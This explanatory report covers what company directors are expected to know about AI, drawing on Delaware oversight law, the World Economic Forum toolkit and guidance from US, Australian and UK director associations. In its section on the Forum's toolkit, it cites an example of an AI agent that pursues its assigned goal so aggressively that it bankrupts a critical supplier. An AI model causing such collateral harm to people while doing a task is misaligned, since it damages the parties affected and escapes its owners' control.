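# What company directors are expected to know about AI: competency frameworks, surveys of boards, and the gap on catastrophic risk

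## What is a board expected to do about AI, and what is a director competency framework?

A director competency framework is a published statement of what a company director should know, be able to do or ask about a subject. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many organisations have written one for artificial intelligence, including the World Economic Forum, law firms, advisers to investors, and director associations (membership bodies that train and advise directors). These organisations all worry that boards know too little about AI, and surveys give that worry some support. In one widely quoted finding, 66% of respondents report that their boards have little knowledge of AI.

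How worrying that is depends on what a board is for. Directors oversee the people who build and operate AI systems and do not do that work themselves. The competency frameworks make sense only given that division of labour.

### Board, management and committees

Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company. They hire staff, buy software, launch products and handle daily problems. The board sits above them. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the main international standard, which governments revised in 2023, a board guides strategy, chooses the chief executive and replaces one who fails. It also oversees how the company handles risk, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. American law separates the two roles less strictly. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the Delaware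 Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, executives manage large companies under the board's direction.

For AI, this means that management picks, tests and repairs the model. The board decides whether the company should use AI for a given purpose, how much to spend and what limits to set, and then checks that management stays within those limits.

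Most directors of a listed company are non-executives, who hold no other job there. They serve part-time, meet periodically, and see mainly what management gives them. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, treats this shortage of time and information as the constraint that shaped the rules of governance. To address it, the OECD recommends that non-executives be able to talk to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and to take independent advice at the company's expense.

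The dependence can be severe. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said that its board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. Toner had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of withholding information for years, so this is one side's account of a bitter dispute. If it is accurate, it shows a limit of any competency framework, because even a director like Toner, who was an AI policy researcher by profession, cannot question a launch she has not been told about.

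A full board cannot study everything in depth, so it delegates some work to committees, small groups of directors that each study one area. An audit committee looks at the accounts and internal controls, a nomination committee at candidates for the board, and a risk committee at what could go wrong. Committees monitor and advise, but under the OECD's principles the whole board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Maciejko and three co-authors advise boards to divide AI among their existing committees. The risk committee would take controls, the audit committee the accuracy of public disclosures, and the human capital committee effects on the workforce. One director who understands AI can sit on only so many committees, so under this arrangement several others need to understand it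 a little.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care, which is roughly a duty to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which is a duty to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The test for it comes from *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), quoted in H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a page from an online legal casebook. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were neglecting their duty. Directors can therefore be liable for a sustained failure to oversee a critical risk, but not for carelessness or a bad outcome alone.

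In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit against the company's directors go forward because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) concludes that a board must at least try to put a reasonable monitoring system in place for risks central to the business.

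A more recent case involved Teligent, a generic drug maker whose survival depended on following the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its board never formed an oversight committee or set up compliance reporting, even after learning of possible violations, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026). The court had refused in 2025 to dismiss the oversight claims. In August 2026 it dismissed a similar suit against Boeing's directors, brought after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. Boeing's board and its committees had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, and management had acted on them. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) welcome the decision in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, quoting its statement that the law "does not demand omniscience". Their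 firm represents Boeing, but the contrast with Teligent does not depend on their view of the ruling.

Caremark cases are very hard for plaintiffs to win. The Blue Bell suit was the first to go through a trial, which ended in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still rated a win for the directors as highly probable.

Lawyers have so far had to extrapolate what the duty means for AI. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Matera (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the standard has not changed. In Matera's view, directors need to know where AI systems operate in the company's handling of risk and why those systems matter, but they need not master machine-learning models. Matera would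 also have directors make a named manager responsible, get regular reports, review how well the systems perform, and keep a channel open for bad news to reach them.

Matera is mainly concerned with the AI that companies use to monitor themselves, such as software that screens transactions or sorts internal complaints. If the software misses some wrongdoing, the board receives no warning and so cannot consciously ignore one. But there may be signs that the software itself is failing, such as the number of alerts staying flat while whistleblowers' complaints rise. A director has to understand a little about these systems to recognize that pattern as a possible warning.

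The law therefore requires a working system of oversight but no technical qualification. The Delaware Code requires a director to be a natural person and leaves any further qualifications to the company's charter or bylaws. It also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The OECD's principles likewise treat training after appointment as the normal way to acquire skills, with exceptions for sectors such as banking. However, *The Delaware Way*, an explanation of the law on the state's website, adds that directors should review management's information critically. This is hard to do when a director does not understand the terms in a report, and competency frameworks are meant to fill that gap. The frameworks go further than the law, and a director does not break any rule merely by ignoring them.

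### Three forms of framework

The guidance comes in three usual forms, and many documents mix them.

The simplest kind of framework is a list of what directors should know. In *AI Safety*, a 2024 briefing from the law firm Skadden, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues say boards should know how their company develops and deploys AI, which regulations apply to it, and the benefits and risks of each use. A training body can turn such a list into a course and an exam, but passing the exam doesn't show whether a director will use the knowledge in a meeting.

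Another form is a list of questions to put to management. Maciejko and his co-authors propose four, under the acronym STAR, for boards to repeat quarter after quarter:

- Where exactly will AI create or destroy value, and when do we stop?
- Are our defences developing as fast as AI-powered threats?
- Do we have the data, processes and people to carry this out?
- Where is AI risk acceptable, where is it not, and who answers for it?

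Each question comes with a few indicators and a trigger for escalation, such as spending on AI rising while its effect stays flat. This format suits people with little time. Its weakness is that anybody can ask the questions, but they help only if the person asking can recognise a poor answer.

The last form is a disclosure test, which outsiders apply. A US listed company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before they vote, describing its directors and governance. Many of these statements include a skills matrix, a table showing which skills the company says each director has. Investors and proxy advisors, firms that recommend to investors how to vote, can check the statement for a director with AI experience or a committee responsible for AI. The test is attractive because they can apply it to thousands of companies without meeting any directors, but it relies on what each company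 writes about its own board.

### Literacy, fluency and expertise

Frameworks and surveys use several terms for how much a director knows about AI. This report defines three of them. AI literacy is enough understanding to follow a briefing and ask relevant questions. AI fluency is enough understanding to test management's answers. AI expertise is professional experience with AI that a company attributes to a director, usually in its proxy statement.

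Suppose a bank's executives tell the board that the new customer chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly. A literate director, who might be a retired retailer who has taken a short course, knows that such systems can give wrong answers fluently and confidently, and asks what happened to the customers who received them. A fluent director asks who marked the answers, whether the test questions came from real customers, and whether the supplier has changed the model since the test, and notices when the reply doesn't settle the matter. A director with expertise might have run a machine-learning team at a payments company, experience that the bank mentions in its proxy statement.

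The three are not strictly successive levels. Someone who built fraud-detection models ten years ago has expertise in this sense, but may be less help with the chatbot than a colleague who has spent two years reading reports about it. "Fluency" is the least precise of the words, because surveys tend to let directors grade themselves. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article cites a Conference Board figure that 23% of directors describe themselves as fluent in AI, which measures confidence at least as much as skill.

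### The bank and the frontier developer

The board of a bank that buys a chatbot and the board of a company that trains a frontier model both "oversee AI", but their jobs are very different.

The bank is engaged in enterprise AI adoption, which means buying, building and using AI to run an ordinary business. Its board would have to decide whether the chatbot may move customers' money or only answer their questions, and whether to keep it in service after an audit finds that it has been misinforming some borrowers about their loans. If the directors get these decisions wrong, customers suffer, but the bank also bears much of the harm because it pays compensation and fines and loses business.

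Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's board might have to decide whether to release a model after tests suggest that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether to keep training a model that the company cannot yet protect from theft by a foreign intelligence service. These decisions carry catastrophic risk, which here means the risk of mass deaths or comparable harm, mostly to people outside the company.

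Legislators have also begun to define catastrophic risk. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This threshold is much lower than the phrase "mass deaths" might suggest.

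Kumayama and colleagues warn that the line between developing an AI system and deploying one can be hard to draw. A bank that adapts a model it bought, for example, does some of both. They also give an example of an ordinary company harming outsiders on a large scale, in which a faulty AI tool for managing supplies disrupts a whole supply chain. Still, few boards of companies that adopt AI will face a decision in which thousands of people might die, while a frontier developer's board may face several.

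The duty of oversight does not close this gap by itself. It clearly could apply to a frontier developer. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, puts companies whose essence is AI first among the settings where a claim might succeed. But directors owe this duty to the corporation. Stockholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages generally go to the company. In the Blue Bell lawsuit, the deaths of people who ate the company's ice cream mattered because they led to losses for the business.

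For the bank this is mostly enough, since directors who protect the company from loss will also prevent much of the harm to customers. But a developer cannot lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost other people many times that. The OECD's principles tell boards to take account of affected communities, but the aim remains the best interest of the company and its shareholders. The bank's directors can largely answer the last STAR question, about where AI risk is acceptable, from the bank's balance sheet, but the developer's directors cannot do the same because other people would bear most of the possible loss.

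## What does the World Economic Forum's toolkit ask directors to know?

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, published *Empowering AI Leadership: An Oversight Toolkit for Boards of Directors* in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. The toolkit is very long, with a list of AI topics directors should know and many pages of questions for them to ask. It has no disclosure test for outsiders to apply.

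### Who wrote it, and where its duties come from

Fellows from five companies wrote the toolkit with the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco. The companies were the consultancy Accenture, the Spanish bank BBVA, IBM, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Japanese drinks group Suntory. Ana Rollán of BBVA led the project. The partners included the law firm Latham & Watkins, the software company Splunk and one director association, the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). According to the World Economic Forum's launch press release, *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), the wider group included more than 100 companies in six countries, and the work took a year.

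Several of these companies sell AI or advice about it, and the toolkit encourages companies to adopt it. Eight of its 13 modules concern strategy, and one opens with Accenture's estimate that AI could raise profitability in 16 industries by an average of 38%. VentureBeat also noticed the emphasis on adoption, titling its 2020 article *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies*. But the strategy modules also include questions about ethics and risk, so the toolkit isn't purely promotional.

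The toolkit derives the board's duties from the 2015 G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, applying each of the Principles' requirements for boards to AI. According to the World Economic Forum's module on responsibilities, governance lawyers at the centre's member companies then reviewed the analysis, and directors tested it on boards that piloted the toolkit.

One principle, for example, tells directors to act in good faith, with due care and "on a fully informed basis". For AI, the authors turn this into an effort to be informed about five things:

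- how management uses AI in its strategy and plans to use it
- what benefits management expects, and how many have arrived
- whether the use fits the company's values and ethical standards
- what risks it brings, inside and outside the company
- which changes in law affect it.

Another principle is that directors should have accurate, relevant and timely information. In the toolkit, this means access to management, other employees and third parties, and to qualified advisers at no cost to the director. The list under a third principle, on reviewing strategy and risk policy, is much longer and includes competitors' use of AI, customers' privacy and which failures the company will tolerate.

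This reasoning makes a good case that AI falls within directors' existing duties, but it can't show how much they need to know, because "fully informed" has no fixed measure. The authors add that their analysis is not legal advice.

### How the modules work

The eight strategy modules cover brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, the operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development. Four "control" modules cover audit, ethics, governance and risk. The toolkit also has a module on the responsibilities common to the rest, and a glossary. Most modules contain a description of the topic, the board's responsibilities, tools for oversight, a suggested agenda for a board discussion, and further reading.

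Directors can read the modules separately and pick the ones that match their committee work, but the toolkit strongly recommends the ethics module to every director. It also advises reading the whole guide, which is a lot to ask of people who serve part-time. The governance module alone is 19 pages long, and the one on competitive strategy is 18.

The World Economic Forum's *Competitive Strategy* contains the most direct test of what directors know. Directors rate how well informed the board is on a list of topics, as "more than sufficient", "sufficient" or "insufficient". The topics cover matters outside the company, such as what rivals do with AI and how customers' expectations are changing, and matters inside it, such as what management spends on AI and why projects run late. The rating covers what directors know and whether they can get information and expert advice when they need it.

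Directors then question management. They might ask how executives would use AI to attack the company if they worked for a competitor, who advises them on AI and whether they are satisfied with the advice, or by what measure a new system is better than the process it replaced. Directors can judge the replies using the acronym SCEPTIC, which stands for specificity, candour, evidence, planning, thoroughness, involvement (whether the answer draws on real-world experience) and consistency. A final table suggests remedies, such as meeting the mid-level managers and teams who build the systems if the board lacks inside information.

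SCEPTIC is meant to help directors recognise a poor answer, but its help is limited because the seven checks aren't specific to AI and would suit a proposal for a new factory equally well. The bank's 97% figure for its chatbot is specific, consistent and backed by data, so it could pass most of them. The toolkit also doesn't describe what counts as "sufficient" knowledge in the self-rating, so the directors who know least may be the worst judges of their own board.

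The risk module reuses these tools and adds the idea of risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that a company is prepared to take. Directors should know how AI can fail, for example when flawed data leads to bad pricing decisions, discriminatory recommendations or medical misdiagnoses, and where AI fits in the company's existing risk plan. The worst harms the module names, which include deaths from faulty models, are still far short of catastrophic risk. In the suggested agenda, directors ask which AI risks most endanger the organisation, what it has done about them, who is responsible for managing them, and whether the people who build and use the systems have an incentive to take the right amount of risk.

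The module gives an example of why a board might care about a technical choice. A European financial institution found its models too complex to explain and replaced them with simpler ones. The new models lost some predictive power, but employees accepted them more readily and biases were easier to find.

The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity* takes ten principles from the Forum's earlier guidance on cyber-resilience and adds AI to each. The second, "Command of the subject", comes close to a competency requirement. Directors should get an orientation when they join and regular updates on threats, with independent experts available on request. The board should discuss whether its members have the skills to oversee AI's cyber-risks, whether the responsible officer can see every part of the company where AI may be present, and whether management reports on threats from other organisations'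 use of AI.

According to the ethics module, directors should understand that a system can learn bias from its data, that many systems cannot explain a particular decision, and that some act too fast for a person to override. They should also know that many published AI ethics codes are aspirational and contain few specific commitments, so copying one is not enough. The module's tools guide a board in setting up a separate AI ethics board, choosing its members and judging the code it drafts. Directors also have to ask how to support that body without compromising its independence, what information they need to keep up with new ethical problems, and how they would learn of unethical practices in their own company.

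On this last question, the module recommends that employees and outsiders with a complaint have direct, confidential access to an independent director. This is one of the more valuable ideas in the toolkit because it lets complaints bypass management.

### An insurer works through the governance module

The World Economic Forum's *Governance* is about who decides what. Its main tool is a worksheet that lists dozens of activities involving AI, which a board works through in four steps.

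Imagine a car insurer that uses a model to price each policy based on the driver's age, address, vehicle and claims history. The chair of its risk committee used to run hospitals and has no technical background.

The chair first crosses out whatever the company does not do, such as operating robots. Most of the list survives. For each remaining activity, the chair then works out whether anyone governs it now, and whether the present committee is well enough informed to continue. Next comes the structure: whether the insurer needs an AI ethics board, and whether to use an existing board committee, retrain its members or create a new one. Finally the chair gives each body or executive a role, such as reviewing, approving, deciding, advising or carrying out. Part of the finished worksheet might look like this:

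| Activity | What the chair finds | Roles the chair assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing biased data | Nobody has checked whether address acts as a stand-in for ethnicity | Chief actuary carries out checks; ethics board advises; risk committee reviews |
| Trading accuracy against fairness and transparency | The pricing team decides alone | Chief actuary recommends; risk committee approves |
| Responding to failures | The team could return to last year's prices, but has not defined when it would | Chief actuary decides; risk committee reviews |
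| Giving customers recourse | Complaints staff cannot see how the model reached a price | Head of customer service carries out; risk committee receives reports |

To fill in these rows, the chair has to ask whether the claims records represent the people the insurer now wants to cover, since they include only drivers it accepted in the past. The module calls this problem selection bias. The chair must also find out whether a person approves each price, can override the model, or has no part in the decision, and whether staff can explain why a customer's premium doubled, trace the decision months later and review it.

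The exercise would help this insurer, because a report on the model's accuracy could easily have left out the problem with addresses, and now a named executive has to deal with it. But the module does not tell the chair how to test whether address stands in for ethnicity, or how large a price difference between groups is too large. For that, the chair still depends on the chief actuary or an outside adviser. The worksheet builds AI literacy but does much less to give a director the fluency to test the actuary's answer.

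### What has dated, and whether the Forum has replaced it

The modules' references carry dates from July and August 2019, and the text is outdated. Its examples of AI are systems that recognise faces, translate, recommend films, predict when equipment will break, and answer questions from customers and employees. The introduction does not mention large language models. It describes general AI as robots that think and act like people, and says this is "many years away". The governance module describes California's 2020 privacy law as upcoming. The risk module cites a Forum study in which 45% of IT executives expected an AI machine to sit on a corporate board by 2025.

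Under the governance module, companies check that the data used to train a system is accurate and unbiased. The car insurer can do this with its own claims records, but a company that rents a language model from an outside developer usually can't inspect the training data. Its directors need to ask what the developer tested and what happens when the developer changes the model.

*From systems of record to systems of trust* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion article on the Forum's website, discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It gives the example of an agent that does exactly what the company set it to do, but renegotiates purchasing contracts so effectively that a critical supplier collapses. Sharma advises boards to require human approval for high-stakes actions, examine the goal an agent pursues rather than each of its decisions, and hold a named executive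 accountable for what it does.

The worksheet in the 2020 governance module already covered some of this, including setting a system's objective, deciding whether people can override it, and keeping track of systems that the central IT department does not run. Sharma's most useful addition is a drill in which management defends one of an agent's real decisions as if under legal scrutiny. This matters because a company may have a good policy and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. But Sharma gives no figures for the claim that most boards are probably underinsured against AI negligence. Sharma also warns that an agent's actions extend the board's liability, but does not distinguish the company's liability from its directors', which the Caremark test limits much more tightly.

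The World Economic Forum does not appear to have revised or replaced its toolkit for boards. *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022) announced a guide that builds on it, but for executives. *Our Reports*, the list kept by the Forum's AI Global Alliance, includes papers on agents and responsible AI and a playbook for investors, but no new toolkit for directors. The 2020 edition remains online, and its web version still describes general AI as many years away.

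### Directors who use AI themselves

The toolkit is mostly about AI that the company uses and the board oversees. In September 2026 the Forum published Jørgensen's article on what happens when directors use AI in their own work. Jørgensen expects this use to narrow the information gap between boards and executives. A director with an AI system can analyse a proposal, compare scenarios and look for risks without waiting for management to do it.

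That could change what counts as reasonable diligence. Regulators, investors and courts might begin to judge directors by what they could have learned with the available tools, as well as by what they knew. Suppose complaints about prices at the car insurer had come mostly from two districts for years, and an AI system could have found the pattern in the board's own papers. Directors who never looked might find it harder to excuse their ignorance.

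Jørgensen thinks boards may then choose directors less for their accumulated knowledge and more for judgement, curiosity and courage. Jørgensen leaves open whether this would widen the pool of candidates, by lowering the knowledge and experience required, or shrink it, by making the job riskier. Jørgensen still wants boards to have enough AI literacy to oversee the company's risks and opportunities, and to revisit their skills matrices.

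The argument is a forecast, and so far there is little evidence for it. Jørgensen cites a finding that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should remain with humans, but it comes from an index published by Board Intelligence, where Jørgensen runs board development. The article also cites a Deloitte survey from July 2026, in which nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work. This suggests that the use of AI in boardrooms is still at an early stage, and without a common practice, a court would have little to measure a director against.

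The Caremark test is a further obstacle, because failing to run software would rarely amount to conscious neglect. Investors and regulators seem more likely to raise expectations first. AI tools can also find contradictions in the board papers, but not a failed test that management kept back.

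## What do director associations tell their members to learn?

Director associations, unlike the World Economic Forum, have updated their guidance every year or two since ChatGPT came out, and some now ask more of directors. In 2023 the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) mainly wanted its members to know the basics. By 2025 it was telling boards to check directors' AI credentials and assess their competence.

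The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and the UK's Institute of Directors (IoD) have also written detailed guides. All three associations say that directors need to ask good questions more than they need deep technical knowledge. There is a good case for this, but directors also need to be able to judge the answers they get. These three associations are a small sample, since the Global Network of Director Institutes has 26 members, which represent more than 150,000 directors and other governance professionals (GNDI, 2025).

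### NACD: from a primer to credential checks

NACD's primer *AI and Board Governance* (2023) explains that a machine-learning system finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so its output is only as good as the data. It covers six common risks: bias, outputs that nobody can explain, loss of privacy, security failures, misuse, and drift (changes in a model's behaviour over time). NACD wrote that directors "do not need a deep understanding of AI operations" but should always try to understand how AI can create value.

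NACD's explanation of drift, one of these basics, is misleading. NACD said that models keep changing as people use them, but most language models of the time stayed fixed between their developers' updates. An unchanged model could still perform worse as users' questions became less like its training data. A director who had learned NACD's version might ask how the company stops its chatbot from learning bad behavior from users, and miss the more useful question of what happens when the supplier replaces the model.

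In May 2024, NACD published a short article by Kim Box, who sits on several company boards. Box (2024), in *How to Build the Board’s AI Competency*, lists six competencies that every board needs:

- a basic understanding of AI, including machine learning, computer vision and algorithms
- the ability to assess what AI does to the business, and where it is critical
- business judgement about AI strategy, policies, investments and risks
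- a framework for governing AI
- an understanding of the ethics of AI and the implications of decisions about it
- continuous learning.

Only the first is mainly about the technology, and it doesn't mention language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The fourth is something a board sets up rather than knowledge a director needs. Box recommends courses for non-technical people, case studies of both failed and successful projects, and long discussions with management about its AI plans. Box also says each director should draw up a personal learning plan, and calls access to an expert "essential", whether the expert sits on the board or advises it.

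NACD's fullest account of what directors should know is the October 2024 report of its Blue Ribbon Commission, *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (Kenny and Denzel, 2024). Each year NACD appoints a commission of directors, investors and specialists to study a hard problem for boards. The 2024 report covers technology in general, and generative AI is only one of 13 entries on its list of technologies to watch, which the Commission took from the White House. Most of the report's ten recommendations are about how the board organises its work. For example, the Commission suggests that boards review the spending limits above which management needs their approval, because a pilot of a new technology may cost too little to need approval but still carry serious legal or reputational risk.

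Two of the ten recommendations are about directors' own knowledge. A board should define "technology proficiency" for its particular business, then evaluate its directors against that definition. The Commission doesn't give a single definition, since companies use different technologies, but it says every director should have some proficiency, just as every director should be able to read a balance sheet. It also lists attributes to look for, such as curiosity, a habit of continuous learning, and enough fluency to ask about the knock-on effects of a technology. The first is the ability "to enable and not impede progress by the management team". This is an odd requirement, because a director's job includes stopping management when necessary, and a director who understands a system well may have good reason to impede it.

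The Commission then describes how to build a learning plan. The board identifies the trends that affect its industry, decides which technologies its members must be able to discuss, and sets expectations for each director. Directors and executives should attend some of the training together so that they share a vocabulary. One commissioner's board holds bimonthly webinars on emerging technology, but attendance is optional, so the directors who most need them may not come.

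Many commissioners favoured evaluating directors through 360-degree assessments, in which the people who work with a director give their views. One commissioner's board hires an outside firm to do this every other year and changes the firm to prevent bias. The Commission says boards should set a baseline of proficiency for new directors, but it warns against appointing one "technology expert" to educate everybody else, because the board may rely too heavily on that person. Before recruiting, a board should ask what it means by expertise, whether it is giving one person a job that belongs to everyone, how a lone expert would fit with technology work that spans departments, and whether the appointment will lead to demands for a seat for every other specialism.

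### What NACD tells a board to do, step by step

Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, turn much of this into practical advice about AI. Sandlin manages NACD's material on digital and cybersecurity governance, and the other two are academics. They wrote the guide with staff of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium led by chief executives that aims to speed up the deployment of AI. It divides the board's work into strategy, capital allocation, risk and technology competency. A board that followed it would do roughly the following:

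1. Agree on why AI matters to the company, what the board's role is, and how the board will perform it.
2. Set a schedule of briefings, with monthly or even fortnightly reports if quarterly meetings are too slow, and discuss AI at the annual strategy retreat.
3. Review AI spending in the annual budget, and ask for updates on promising pilots that would be too small to reach the board otherwise.
4. Get a map from management of the AI tools in use, the data they can reach and how the company governs them, and add AI to the company's existing system for managing risk.
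5. Write AI into the committees' charters, and make sure that named executives are responsible for it.
6. Have the nominating and governance committee add AI to the skills matrix, verify any AI credentials that directors claim, arrange education, and assess directors' AI competence in their regular evaluations.

The sixth step is the most demanding thing any of the three associations asks of individual directors. The credential check is especially useful because a skills matrix otherwise relies on the company's own claims. Sandlin and colleagues also say that all directors need foundational knowledge and that a board can't rely on one expert or committee.

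For each area of work, the guide lists "green flags" and "red flags". One green flag is that a realistic share of AI pilots, perhaps 15–25%, goes into full use, and one red flag is that leaders are reluctant to end failing pilots. Such benchmarks give directors something to compare answers with. But the guide gives no source for the 15–25% range, and management could reach it by choosing easy pilots.

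The guide also gives examples of training. At one company, directors had to decide how the board should respond to a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The exercise exposed gaps in the company's processes. Another board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, one from its own company, one from a competitor and one from a neighbouring industry, and then planned full-day workshops. Sandlin and colleagues call these practices successful, but they don't name the companies, and their evidence is mostly that directors became more engaged.

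### Australia: a "minimum viable understanding"

AICD writes its guidance with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Their 2024 edition set out eight elements of AI governance. The second edition, AICD's *A Director’s Guide to AI Governance* (2026), came out in June 2026 and uses a model with four parts:

- strategy, which covers strategic direction, risk appetite and values, and priorities and resources
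- structure, which covers responsibilities, decision-making and escalation, and reporting
- practices, which cover legal compliance, risk management, and policies and procedures
- enablers, which cover technology, AI literacy and culture, and consultation with the people affected.

In an article about the first edition, AICD said that fitting AI into existing frameworks for governing IT was problematic. The new edition is more flexible. It says that many organisations can manage AI through their existing risk management, and that not all need a dedicated AI committee, provided that the board can see how the organisation uses AI and knows enough about AI to understand it.

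AICD's standard for each director is a "minimum viable understanding" of AI, enough to ask the right questions, make informed strategic decisions and ensure that suitable structures are in place. The first part of the guide is in effect a syllabus for this, although AICD doesn't present it as one. It explains how traditional AI, which performs defined tasks, differs from generative AI and from agents, and why AI can be harder to predict and explain than software with fixed rules. It also covers which words in a management paper may be a sign of AI, such as "algorithm", "predictive analytics" or "agent". Another section explains tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers now generally charge, because growing use of agents has been pushing up companies' bills. Finally, the guide distinguishes between harms caused by AI systems failing, by people deliberately misusing them and by companies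 using them recklessly.

Directors also need to understand the AI tools they use themselves. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, has built an agent that helps its directors analyse board papers. In a 2026 judgment, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court saw nothing inherently wrong with such help, but warned directors against quietly coming to rely on computer summaries without an agreed policy. AICD tells directors not to treat a summary as a substitute for reading the papers. That advice is more cautious than Jørgensen's forecast that AI will narrow the gap between boards and executives.

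AICD suggests, in no order of preference, that a board that finds it lacks the necessary skills can train its members, recruit someone who has them, or set up an advisory committee of experts. Its best example of training is Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, whose board is taking a series of sessions alongside the executives. The series began with culture and transformation, then covered responsible AI, and then the technology itself. The board also gets a quarterly update on AI. Separately, the bank's executives meet every month to watch staff demonstrate AI systems live and to question the people who built them.

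### The UK: twelve principles and more than 90 questions

IoD's *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025) updates a paper from 2023. Its principles come from a framework that Pauline Norstrom, who runs an AI consultancy, first published in 2020. In shortened form, they are:

1. Monitor regulation and politics, including geopolitics.
2. Keep auditing which AI systems are in use and what they do.
3. Assess the impact and risks for the business and for others it affects.
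4. Make the board accountable for AI governance.
5. Set high-level goals for AI that fit the organisation's values.
6. Empower an independent review committee with members from across the organisation.
7. Check, document and secure data.
8. Train people to use AI effectively and responsibly.
9. Comply with privacy requirements.
10. Build in security from the start.
11. Test systems, and withdraw any that turn out to cause harm.
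12. Review systems and governance regularly.

The IoD's expectations of directors are scattered among the questions that follow each of its twelve principles. None of the principles is about what a director must personally know, and even the eighth is mainly about the workforce. One question is whether the board has the "capability and confidence" to evaluate AI's risks and opportunities. Others are whether the board can follow the logic behind the company's AI systems, and whether senior leaders have learned to challenge assumptions and ask for sources. The IoD also wants directors to notice when a board paper may contain material that an AI system has made up. Warning signs include confident claims with no source, a sudden change of tone, and summaries that nobody can trace back to data.

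The IoD says more about the powers boards should have over AI than about what directors should know. It recommends that the board keep a final veto over any AI system, including those already in use. It also recommends that the review committee, whose members come from departments such as legal, HR and IT, be able to pause or veto a project.

The paper has more than 90 questions for boards, most of which a director could answer with yes or no. The IoD says boards that can answer yes can use the guide to support their "continued leadership" and boards that aren't sure have an opportunity to improve, but the paper doesn't discuss boards that answer yes incorrectly.

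### How the three compare

| | NACD (US) | AICD (Australia) | IoD (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required of every director | Foundational knowledge of AI, plus a level of proficiency that each board defines | A "minimum viable understanding" | No stated minimum; asks whether the board as a whole is capable |
| One specialist on the board | Optional, and never a substitute for the others' knowledge | One of three ways to fill a gap | No recommendation; asks for a director or committee accountable for AI |
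| Keeping knowledge current | A continuous learning plan and regular briefings | Continuing education; larger boards may bring in an expert periodically | A general commitment to continuous learning |
| Testing that learning took place | Evaluations of directors and checks on credentials, but no pass mark | No test for directors | No test for directors beyond the board's own answers |

The last row shows the main difference. All three associations tell directors to keep learning, but only NACD tells boards to check whether directors have done so. NACD lets each board set its own standard, so a board that knows little could set a low standard and meet it. Directors evaluating a colleague may also miss gaps in knowledge that they share.

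Organisations other than director associations have also written guides. The business school INSEAD has five principles for boards, and the international standard ISO/IEC 38507, published in 2022, gives governing bodies guidance on their organisation's use of AI. In January 2026 the US nonprofit EqualAI published its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, with comments from lawyers at WilmerHale. The playbook has four steps: find out where the company uses AI and how risky each use is, organise the board to oversee it, adopt protocols for managing it, and educate people. It also advises boards to consider whether to elect directors who are literate in AI.

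EqualAI's account of what directors should know just repeats the six competencies from Box's article. A short article by one director has become a reference point for other guides, though Box cites no research showing that these six matter most. More usefully, EqualAI lists what courts look at when they assess a board's oversight in other fields. These include whether a committee was responsible for the critical risk, whether management withheld key reports, and whether the minutes record regular discussion, all of which a director can check without knowing how a model works.

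### Are good questions enough?

Deloitte states the shared position that no director can claim to have all the answers, but all of them can commit to asking the important questions.

Many serious failures of oversight are not technical. A Blue Bell director with no knowledge of microbiology could still have asked which food-safety reports reached the board. Directors can ask equally simple questions about AI, such as whether the company has a list of its AI systems, who is responsible for each one, and who can switch it off. A director without technical training can recognize that a missing list is a problem.

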